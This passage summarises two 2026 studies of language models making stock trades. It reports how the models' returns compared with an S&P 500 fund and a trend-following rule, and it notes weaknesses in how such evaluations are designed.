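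Wang includes costs and scores individual decisions, but only part of the test data is from after the models' training. Of 9,101 purchases and sales in 2020, 2022 and 2026, 50 percent beat the S&P 500 fund over the next five days. From January to November 2026, with company names hidden, the models' average returns ranged from −0.6 to 8.1 percent, while the fund returned 12.1 percent and a simple trend-following rule returned 19.0 percent. Runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so a contest that runs each model once can easily rank them in the wrong order.

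*Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trading system that combines language models with a momentum strategy. Its paper-trading account gained 34.5 percent between March 11 and August 28, 2026, against 14.4 percent for an S&P 500 fund, with a larger drawdown than the fund. However, the account ran on the system's fixed fallback rules, so its return is weak evidence of how well language models predict prices.
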